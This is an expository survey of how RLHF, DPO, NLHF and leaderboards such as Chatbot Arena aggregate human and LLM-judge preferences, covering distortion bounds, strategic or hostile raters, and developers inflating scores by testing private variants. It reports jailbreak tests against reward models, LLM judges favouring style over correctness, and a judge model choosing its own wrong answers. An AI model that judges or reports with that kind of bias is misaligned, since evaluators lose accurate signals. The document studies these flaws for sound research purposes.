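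Borda scores also depend on which responses raters happen to see. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, and collecting more votes doesn't correct this. The team estimated how much different groups valued each answer to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, then looked for similar reversals. In 20% of the questions, changing how often each answer came up could change the ranking, and in 9% it could change the winner.

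Giving evaluators conflicting instructions has the same effect as combining votes from evaluators who disagree. Anthropic's HH dataset mixes votes on which response is more helpful with votes on which is more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness votes scored the harmful answer above a safe one 3.7% of the time, and a model trained on both kinds of vote did so 25.1% of the time. They then trained a reward model that gives each response a range of scores, which is wide where the votes conflict. Ranking responses by the low end of their range lowered the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two percentage points.

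### Noisy votes and the strength of a preference

A vote shows which response someone preferred but not how strongly. Votes still carry some information about strength, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose each person assigns each response $x$ a utility $u(x)$ between 0 and 1 and picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to one person at a time. Here $\beta$, which is unrelated to the penalty strength in RLHF, sets how consistently people pick the response with higher utility.

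In this invented example, a majority slightly prefers x and a minority strongly prefers y:

| Group | Utility of x | Utility of y | Picks x when β = 5 | Picks x when β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 62% | 99% |
| Minority (40%) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1% | 0% |
| Everyone | 0.40 | 0.70 | 38% | 60% |

Response y is better on average. When β is 5, members of the majority often pick y despite their slight preference for x, while the minority almost never picks x. So x wins only 38% of comparisons, and y rightly gets the higher reward. When β is 50, the majority picks x nearly every time, so the result depends almost entirely on how many people prefer each response. x wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, although nobody's utilities have changed. x overtakes y at a β of about 16.

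The shape of $\sigma$ explains the reversal. The curve is almost straight near the middle, so a preference twice as strong moves the win rate about twice as far from 50%, and the pooled vote follows average utility. The curve flattens towards the ends, so someone who already picks y 99% of the time can't add much to y's win rate by preferring it more strongly. Consistent raters, whom developers would normally want, therefore reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

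If a developer collects only one vote per person, a split result could mean that everyone wavers or that two groups firmly disagree. The developer could find out which by asking the same people again.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same effect as a weight on each user. Under some simplifying assumptions, RLHF learns a reward that is a weighted average of users' preferences, in which people with firm views get the least weight. In the paper's two-option example, 70% of users mildly prefer one option, and RLHF selects it no matter how much the other 30% dislike it.

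### How large the loss can be

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio called distortion:

$$\text{distortion}=\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility obtained}}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example with a β of 50, the distortion is 0.70/0.40 = 1.75. A training method's distortion is the highest value this ratio can reach in any population, given unlimited votes.

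Some distortion is unavoidable. When each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 for a β of 5 and 25 for a β of 50. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose votes contain no useful information. A minority values one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The majority values the special response at 0 and the others at some small amount, say 0.1. With a β of 5 and a minority of just under 20%, every pair of responses splits the vote 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the votes look like coin flips, so any method can only guess which response is special. Its distortion is then about 2.5. The flattening of the curve makes this possible: the minority's preference is ten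 times as strong as the majority's but moves a win rate only four times as far from 50%.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the lowest distortion that this limit allows. It replaces the reward model with a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy, a random person compares a response from each policy, and the player whose response wins gains a point. NLHF returns an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half of its comparisons against any other allowed policy. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the equilibrium is a mixture of the three.

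The proof takes one step. Let $U$ be average utility, $\pi$ the NLHF policy and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest average utility. Since $\pi$ wins at least half the time against $\pi^*$,

$$0\;\le\;P(\pi\succ\pi^*)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\left[\tfrac14\,U(\pi)-\ell_\beta\,U(\pi^*)\right],\qquad \ell_\beta=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}$$

The second inequality replaces the curve with two straight lines, one with the curve's steepest slope, 1/4, and one with its average slope between 0 and β, $\ell_\beta$. Rearranging gives $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi)\le 1/(4\ell_\beta)$, which equals the lower limit above.

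RLHF and DPO, which have the same distortion in this analysis, do worse. The table shows how the worst case grows when β is large.

| Method | Policy can move freely | Policy must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
| NLHF | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between β and β²/4 | At least exponential in β |

The exponential case arises when most comparisons involve responses that the policy can't produce. In another invented example, β is 5 and 97% of people value response a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1. The other 3% value b at 1 and the rest at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve c. Response b beats c 3.6% of the time and a beats c 3.2% of the time, so b gets a higher reward than a, even though a wins 71% of their rare direct comparisons. If the starting model almost never writes c and the policy must stay close to that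 model, RLHF shifts the policy towards b, which has an average utility of 0.03, against 0.19 for a. NLHF uses the direct comparisons between a and b, and chooses a.

Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when raters compare responses sampled from the starting model, which is closer to common practice. In their example, people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, which makes β about 4.6. NLHF's worst case is then 2.34, and the corresponding upper limit for RLHF, when the policy can move freely, is 5.5.

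NLHF doesn't fix the problem in the example with x and y. When β is 50, x wins 60% of comparisons, so NLHF also chooses x. It avoids the extra distortion that comes from fitting one reward, but it can't recover information missing from the votes.

### Recovering the average

To do better, developers need either more information about who cast each vote or an assumption about how people differ. They also have to decide what to maximise. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only an affine combination of different users' rewards (a weighted sum plus a constant) is well defined, and the simplest such combination is the average.

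Other ways of combining rewards fail because votes determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant. Suppose type A values x at 3 and y at 0, and type B values x at 1 and y at 2. A developer who wants to maximise the reward of the worse-off type would choose x, because its lowest reward is 1 and y's is 0. Adding 10 to both of type A's rewards changes no votes, but the developer would now choose y, whose lowest reward is 2 while x's is still 1. The average favours x in both cases. This limit on what can be learned from votes is not a moral reason to ignore the worst-off, and a developer with another way to compare people's welfare could still put them first.

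The average reward across people can't in general be recovered from anonymous votes, so Shirali and colleagues propose collecting one of two richer kinds of data. The less demanding kind records which pairs of votes came from the same person. DPO in effect treats the average of everyone's choice probabilities as the choice probability of an average person, and the resulting error grows with how much people differ. Developers can use the linked votes to estimate that variation and add a correction term. The correction is approximate, but in a small simulation it moved the policy towards the responses with the highest average reward.

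In the more expensive kind, someone from every user type votes on every pair, and training keeps only the unanimous votes. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that a person picks x over y are $e^{g}$, where $g$ is that person's reward for x minus their reward for y. If people vote independently, the odds of everyone picking x rather than everyone picking y are the product of their individual odds, $e^{g_1+g_2+\cdots}$. The unanimous votes therefore give the sum of the reward differences, and dividing by the number of voters gives the average.

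This method discards most of the data. In the example with a β of 50, one person from each group would agree less than 1% of the time. Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three user types, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy must discard every split vote. They tested the method on three simulated user types who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and it raised DPO's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they redrew the votes on each pair until all three types agreed, so the test didn't measure the effect of discarding data. As a less wasteful alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabeling the data with the result. Developers can do this only if they know each rater's type.

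Aouad and colleagues need no information about raters. They assume that disagreement is symmetric, so that for every person who likes a response more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility. Their method fits only which response wins each pair and ignores the margin, which strong preferences distort. On simulated people modelled on real users, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, even though the simulation didn't enforce symmetry. When symmetry fails badly, as in the example with x and y, the method still favors the majority's choice.

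### Keeping more than one reward

A developer can also use several reward models instead of choosing a single reward. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of reward models whose disagreements match people's. If 60% of raters prefer x to y, then reward models with 60% of the total weight should score x higher. The method needs several raters for each pair, but no information about who they are.

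Training starts with one reward model fitted to the vote shares. Each additional model learns from the remaining errors, and then the method adjusts all the weights. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known. But an approximately calibrated set can be small, because the number of models needed depends on the error allowed, not on the number of raters.

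On four datasets, two to four reward models together often matched the vote shares better than any single model could. The comparison slightly favors the multiple models, because the single model could only pick a winner for each pair. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split, but it attributes the split to inconsistency in one hypothetical user's choices.

The benefit to users depends on how the developer deploys the set. In the example with x and y, showing both responses and letting people choose would give an average utility of 0.76, more than either response alone. Picking one at random in proportion to the votes would give only 0.52 when β is 50, less than always showing y. Vote shares contain no more information about how strongly people feel than the votes themselves, so calibrating to them can't show that the minority cares more.

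*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) keeps a separate reward for each person. Training a full reward model per person would be impractical, so the system learns a few shared reward functions and describes each person by a set of weights on them. A group of these personal reward models serves as a jury. The language model writes several candidate responses, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule chosen in advance picks the winner. To keep up with changing values, developers collect a few comparisons from new people and fit only their weights. The data must show which comparisons came from the same person, but 20 per person were enough in Freedman's simulation.

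That simulation used invented jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with moral weights that Freedman wrote by hand. Juries from a single century chose the same response under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, while mixed juries did so in one of three. This suggests the choice of rule matters most when jurors disagree, but three questions and simulated voters are weak evidence. The four rules use only the jurors' rankings, so if 18 of 30 jurors slightly preferred x and 12 strongly preferred y, x would still win a two-way vote. The advantage of a jury over a pooled reward is that anyone can inspect the jury and the rule.

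### Leaderboards that pool votes

Chatbot Arena fits the same formula to its visitors' votes, so the same limits apply to its rankings. Gölz and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, the top-ranked model's average utility could be lower than another model's by a factor of about β. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairings are uneven. They prove that the loss has no upper limit for some uneven patterns of pairings, but they don't show that the site's pattern is one of them.

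A ranking can also hide how voters disagree. Suppose half of voters rank three models A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, so all three models tie. They would also tie if all six possible orders were equally common, but then a third of voters would have B as their favourite, whereas in the first case nobody does. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives a similar example with six models and proposes rankings whose top places fairly represent any large group with shared tastes.

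Outsiders can't apply most of these remedies to the site's public data. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the data doesn't identify voters and that one person may have voted many times. The data does record each prompt's language and task type, and the paper proposes publishing a small set of rankings instead of one. But a poor fit to the one-score model doesn't prove that voters disagree. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests the one-score assumption on the site's votes and links its failures to how similar two models' answers are.

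### Worst cases and typical cases

Distortion bounds describe the worst possible population, and real populations may produce much less distortion. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility when people's deviations from the average have the same distribution for every response. Shirali and colleagues' survey rankings were stable in 80% of questions. In Aouad and colleagues' simulation, standard RLHF disagreed with the population's average preferences only 12% of the time.

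In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned each person's ratings into one perfectly consistent vote, the case in which β is infinite and the theory provides no guarantee. They then checked six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups based on age, gender and coffee expertise. NLHF's distortion for its worst-served group averaged 1.28, far below the worst cases that the bounds allow. This was a mild test because there were only four options and the researchers limited how far any method could move from serving a coffee at random.

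They also tested a method that serves groups differently, which requires knowing each person's group during both training and use. It reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08. Serving a coffee at random gave 1.12, which was also better than NLHF. Compared with random choice, NLHF raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups.

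## Raters and developers with reasons to distort the result

The methods for combining votes treat each vote as an honest report of what a rater prefers. But some raters are careless, and others want a particular result. Developers care even more about the result because a high place on a public leaderboard is good publicity, and they also decide which models to enter.

### Careless, strategic and hostile raters

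A careless rater, who votes without comparing the answers, violates the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that the chance of each vote depends on the difference between two scores. Coin-flip votes shrink any lead one model has over another but can't reverse it. A rater who always picks the answer on the left has the same effect if each model appears on the left half the time.

A strategic rater casts whichever votes will bring the result closest to their real preferences. This breaks the assumption that the way the developer counts votes doesn't affect how people vote. Because the fitted reward ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, a rater can help a favourite by voting against its closest rival, even when they prefer the rival to the other response shown. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how their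 votes are counted.

A hostile rater wants the result to be wrong, or wants a particular model to win regardless of its answers. Error bars are usually calculated as if mistakes were independent and tended to cancel out, but hostile votes all push the same way. Suppose honest raters prefer model A 60% of the time. If 10% of all votes come from hostile raters who always vote against A, its win rate falls to 54%. If more than a sixth do, A loses. One hostile person may also cast many votes from different accounts.

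### A rule that gives nobody a reason to lie

Suppose five raters are choosing how blunt an assistant should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. They want 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and each prefers a result closer to their own level. If the developer takes the mean, honest answers give 0.46. The rater who wants 0.9 can do better by answering 1.0, which raises the mean to 0.48.

If the developer takes the median, the middle answer when all five are in order, the result is 0.4. The rater who wants 0.9 gains nothing by answering 1.0, because the median stays at 0.4. An answer below 0.4 would lower the median, taking it further from 0.9. Raters who want less than 0.4 can likewise only move the median away from what they want, and the rater who wants 0.4 already has it. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by lying, whatever the others do. The median is strategyproof here, unlike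 the mean.

Lying doesn't always make the outcome worse. If all five raters exaggerate as far as it helps them, they answer 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the mean is 0.4, the same as the median of their true preferences. But a developer who studied those answers would see two extreme camps instead of a mostly moderate group.

### What truthfulness costs in RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether RLHF could be strategyproof. In their setting, each of $k$ raters compares $n$ pairs of responses that the developer picked in advance. A rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that differ between raters. A strategic rater votes as if they had other weights, to get a policy they like better. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward under everyone's true weights.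 Research on hostile raters usually assumes instead that someone has corrupted up to a fixed share of the comparisons, whatever their motive.

Choosing the response with the highest average reward can give raters a reason to lie. In one of the paper's examples, responses have two features, which we can call brevity and sourcing. Rater 1 cares only about brevity and rater 2 only about sourcing. Response a has 0.5 of each, while b has 0.75 of brevity and no sourcing. If both raters report honestly, a wins with a total reward of 1 against 0.75. If rater 1 pretends to dislike sourcing as much as rater 2 likes it, their reports on sourcing cancel out, only brevity counts, and b wins. Rater 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

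In the worst case, a single liar can reduce the average reward from near its maximum to almost nothing by claiming to love a feature that nobody, including the liar, cares about. In this extreme example, the liar claims a preference as strong as all the honest raters' preferences combined. Scaling every rater's preferences to the same overall size would prevent this.

However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method, which gives raters no incentive to lie, gets at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward in the worst case, where $k$ is the number of raters. This holds no matter how many comparisons each rater makes. Their proof treats the training problem as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting, and its extension to rules that use chance. Under these results, a strategyproof voting rule must let one voter decide,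 limit the result to two options fixed in advance, or choose at random between such rules.

To see where $1/k$ comes from, suppose five raters each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and about 0 to the others. They all have the same second choice, which is worth 0.99 to each of them. Choosing it gives an average reward of 0.99, while letting any one rater decide gives only about 0.2. Limiting the vote to two options fixed in advance could be even worse, because both might be worthless. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen rater decides, as its main example of a strategyproof rule.

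The median in the bluntness example escapes the theorem because every rater there has one best level and likes other levels less the further away they are. Kleine Buening and colleagues create a similar escape by assuming that the policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the rest. Each feature then becomes a separate question of more or less. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

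1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each rater's votes.
2. Find the range of weights that could plausibly have produced those votes.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across raters, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the policy with the highest reward under the least favourable of these medians.

If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, no lie would pay. With limited data, errors in the estimates leave some room for manipulation, but with high probability a rater gains no more than

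$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails and $C$ is a constant. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large when the rater's comparisons say little about some of the policies that training could produce. Quadrupling the comparisons per rater halves the bound.

The policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

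$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+C_2\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is the price of using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as raters join. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters. Leaving logarithms aside, a developer with ten times as many raters needs a hundred times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second term the same.

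The first term is also too optimistic for some populations. The proof treats the median of a large group as close to its mean, which is safe only when disagreement is roughly symmetric. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it 0.9, the mean is 0.3 but the median is −0.1. The method would then reduce a feature it should increase, and recruiting more raters wouldn't help. The median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so a minority with a lot at stake loses out, as it can under majority voting.

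Kleine Buening and colleagues leave rewards that aren't weighted sums to future work, but real reward models are neural networks. The danger also depends on who is voting. An interest group with a seat on a panel has plenty of reason to plan a misleading vote, unlike a contractor who will never use the model.

### Entering many models and publishing one

A developer can distort a ranking without casting any votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* audited Chatbot Arena using records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team looked for models that companies were testing under code names by collecting comparisons from the site and asking the unnamed models who had made them. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and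 ten from Google. These identifications are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong developer.

The site published scores only for models that the public could use, so a company could test many variants and release the one that scored best. This inflates the published score even if the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus random error, and the highest one probably belongs to a variant whose error raised its score. For ten equally good variants with normally distributed errors, the best score is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score.

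On the site's scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. A model with $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents therefore has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, ignoring ties, which gives these average excesses:

| Equally good variants | Excess in standard errors | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
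| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The team tested this on the site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from it. LMArena also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by as much as 100 points, because the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.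 An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes, which is enough to reorder closely matched models but not to make a weak model look strong.

A technical note from the operators, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates luck from real differences between variants. If the variants' true levels vary as much as the random errors do, half of the winner's average lead is real and half is luck. The operators see the real half as a benefit because they think a benchmark should help developers find their best model, though "best" here means best liked by the site's visitors. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes their complaint that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. The operators then also added the downloadable version to the site.

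### Learning from the voters' prompts

Testing on the site also gives developers data, because a developer that runs its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it. Testing more variants brings in more prompts. The audit estimates that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

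LMArena objected that open models took part in 40.9% of comparisons, not the 8.8% that it attributed to the audit. The figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The audit's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding models with downloadable weights brings it to 38.6%.

To estimate how much the data helps, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples taken from the site. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as judge, their win rates against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. The gain from the first model to the third was 26 percentage points, or 112% in relative terms. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% with none of the site's data to 64.4% in the 30% model and 65.9% in the 70% model.

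The operators pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and no human votes, so the 112% is not a gain on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Still, the experiment shows that data from the site can greatly improve results on a benchmark built from the site's prompts. It is harder to say whether that counts as overfitting. Training on visitors' questions might also improve answers to other people's questions, and a multiple-choice test would hardly detect that improvement.

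### The rules in 2026

The site, now called Arena, has adopted some of the audit's recommendations. The table compares the recommendations with Arena's policy as of April 30, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Developers get private results and can withdraw unreleased models |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No cap except the site's capacity |
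| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such quota |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances for public models, with more for new or leading ones |
| List every retired model | A public list |

The main change concerns scores earned before release. The first revised policy (LMArena, 2025) labelled a score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 fresh votes if its developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 2025, under which any model first tested anonymously has a "preliminary" score until it has "enough" fresh votes. If the early votes stay in the calculation, fresh votes only dilute the inflation from lucky early ones, and half of it remains once the total number of votes has doubled.

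Willison criticised the first response from Arena's operators for not addressing unpublished scores, and the 2026 policy still lets developers keep scores private. The operators also have their own interests. When they announced that they were forming a company, they named AI companies' demand for neutral evaluation as a possible source of business.

### Defences and their limits

Careless raters can be detected by showing them the same pair twice with the answers swapped. Someone who always picks the left-hand answer will contradict themselves every time, and someone flipping coins will do so half the time. With ten repeated pairs, a coin-flipper has only about a 5% chance of giving matching verdicts on eight or more. The pairs should have a clear winner, because honest raters also contradict themselves when the answers are close. A person who prefers x to y 60% of the time gives the same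 verdict twice only 52% of the time. Strategic or hostile raters can pass this check by lying consistently.

Reliability models estimate how often each rater is right, usually from agreement with other raters, and weight the votes accordingly. If raters make independent mistakes and each picks the better answer with probability $q$, the best weight is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. This weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, and zero for one who guesses at random. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this approach to alignment.

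The formula assumes that one answer is better for everyone. When tastes differ, a careful rater from a minority group can look unreliable, and reducing that rater's weight widens the representation gap. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adds that most methods for adjusting weights assume honest reports. A strategic rater could earn a high weight on easy pairs, then use it to distort the result on the few pairs that matter.

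Public voting sites also need protection from organised manipulation. LMArena's 2025 policy lists bot detection and daily limits on votes from each IP address, and since September 2025 the site has dropped votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It also discards conversations in which a user tries to identify the model, because blind voting protects a ranking only while voters don't know which model is answering. These filters work best against crude manipulation, and outsiders can't easily check what gets through. The audit did not cover hostile voting, partly because the raw votes were not available.

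Publishing every submission would show readers how many attempts lay behind a score. Publishing only the number of variants would also help, because readers could then subtract roughly the amount given in the table of excesses from the winner's score. Scoring a variant only on votes cast after the developer has chosen it would correct for luck more cleanly. None of these measures stops a developer from testing variants elsewhere, on its own users or with an LLM judge, and entering the one most likely to please the site's visitors. Fresh votes would not correct for this, because they would come from the same visitors.

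## What an automated judge rewards

A developer who uses an LLM judge to choose between variants gets the variant the judge rates highest. The judge's written instructions only partly explain its ratings.

On a benchmark such as Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge reads its instructions, a rubric, the user's prompt and two responses, then writes its reasoning and a verdict. Anyone can read the instructions and the rubric and object to them. But a rubric that lists helpfulness, relevance and concision doesn't specify how much each quality should count, so that depends on the judge's training. The responses also introduce cues that the rubric doesn't mention, such as their order, their formatting and how closely their wording resembles the judge's own. Arena-Hard-Auto's judge writes its own answer before comparing the responses, so a mistake in that answer can become part of the standard it applies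 to them. In their 2024 study of style, Feuer and colleagues call preferences that come from the instructions explicit biases and all others implicit biases.

### Style against substance

To expose the implicit biases, the team gave Arena-Hard-Auto's judge a new rubric with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge had to compare the two answers on each criterion and then give an overall verdict. The team told it not to favour longer answers, but didn't weight the criteria. Most of the models under test were versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B with different further training.

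Each model therefore had an overall score and a score for each criterion. Across four judges, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

These correlations don't prove that style decided the verdicts. Correctness also tracked the overall score closely, so the models with the best style marks mostly had good correctness marks too. The rubric also lists style last, so the judge probably wrote its style verdict just before the overall one. The low correlation for conciseness is harder to explain away, because the rubric asked for conciseness but the overall scores hardly reflected it.

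In a second experiment, the researchers made one kind of change at a time to all of the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change | How the researchers made it | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | GPT-4o mini rewrote each answer with as few different words as possible | 8% |
| Factual error | The researchers changed one important fact per answer | 13% |
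| Shortening | GPT-4o mini cut flourishes, tips, commentary and code comments | 63% |
| Sarcasm | GPT-4o mini rewrote each answer in a rude, jeering tone | 96% |

The gap between 13% and 96% is large, but the two changes also differ greatly in size. In the paper's example, the factual error reverses one piece of advice in a long answer about building a chatbot, while the sarcasm runs through nearly every line. The rubric also asked for a "conversational and friendly" tone, so the judge was partly following instructions when it penalized sarcasm. Human raters might have rejected the sarcastic answers too, but the experiment didn't include any. A fairer test would compare one false sentence with one rude sentence, or add errors until the two penalties matched.

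The 63% fall for shortened answers is better evidence of an unwritten preference because, according to the rubric, short answers typically score higher on conciseness and correctness. But the shortening also removed tips that some readers would have wanted, so part of the penalty may have been for incompleteness.

The judge didn't reward every superficial sign of quality. Adding genuine references to a model's answers cut the score by almost half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary.

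All these penalties come from one small model released in 2024, and a 2026 judge might not impose the same ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites newer work in which judges could be insensitive to edits that should have mattered. That finding is consistent with the weak penalty for factual errors, but the newer work did not repeat the comparison with tone.

### Judge scores and exam scores

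Feuer and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that judges' preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. They support this partly by comparing eight leading models on four leaderboards. Arena-Hard-Auto's scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench's and 0.40 with HELM's. LiveBench and HELM, which use questions with known answers, correlated at 0.94 with each other.

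Eight models are too few to establish a weak correlation. The usual way to put an interval around a correlation is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale so that the error is roughly normal:

$$\tanh^{-1}(0.40)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{8-3}}=0.42\pm0.88$$

The 95% interval for the 0.40 correlation runs from about −0.42 to 0.86, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. The interval also includes the 0.81 for Chatbot Arena. Williams's test, which allows for the same eight models appearing in both correlations, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference between 0.81 and 0.40. Choosing only leading models also tends to weaken correlations, because their scores are close together.

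Chatbot Arena's scores, which come from human votes, correlated at only 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench. So some of the difference between Arena-Hard-Auto's scores and the exam scores may reflect what people like in an answer rather than a fault in the judge.

The team's larger test used SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark), which combines 19 existing benchmarks and contains 152,380 questions with known answers. It gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. These stand in for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, three aims that Anthropic popularised. One model counts as better aligned than another only if it does better on all three.

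The researchers used SOS-Bench to test models after two stages of training. In the first, where a model learns to imitate example answers, larger and more varied datasets raised scores for safety, world knowledge and instruction following. In the second, they applied DPO to the resulting models. The model first trained on the Magpie dataset rose from 18.0 to 40.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto. Its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9, but its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Its instruction following score rose from 36.6 to 38.5, which is within the margin of error because that part of the benchmark has only 740 questions. With two other starting datasets, DPO also raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score and lowered the world knowledge score.

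This is stronger evidence than the eight-model comparison, because each pair of models differs by one training stage. It shows that a judge's score can more than double while exam scores stay nearly the same or decline, but it doesn't show that the models became less honest.

The argument for treating knowledge as honesty is that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it. Feuer and colleagues concede that there is more to honesty than this. A well-informed model can still mislead people, and exams give no credit to a poorly informed model that admits it doesn't know. The knowledge score also includes coding, mathematics and logic puzzles, which a model can fail without lying. One of the safety tests, WMDP, gives higher marks to models that know less about dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons. Ignorance of chemistry could therefore make a model look safer on one part of SOS-Bench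 and less honest on another. A direct test of honesty would ask a model a question in neutral conditions, then check whether it contradicts its answer when a user pushes for a different one.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Some of the rise in score in the DPO experiment may reflect preferences that the labeller and the judge share. GPT-4 produced the preference labels in the training data, a public dataset called UltraFeedback, and Arena-Hard-Auto's standard judge is also a version of GPT-4.

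The simplest case of shared taste is self-preference, in which a judge favours its own answers more than they deserve. Counting how often a judge chooses its own answer can't establish this, because a strong model's answer often is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates deserved from undeserved preference by using maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. It examines the judge's choices on questions that only one of the two competing models had answered correctly. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to one of these maths problems, that solution was right about 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other one right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

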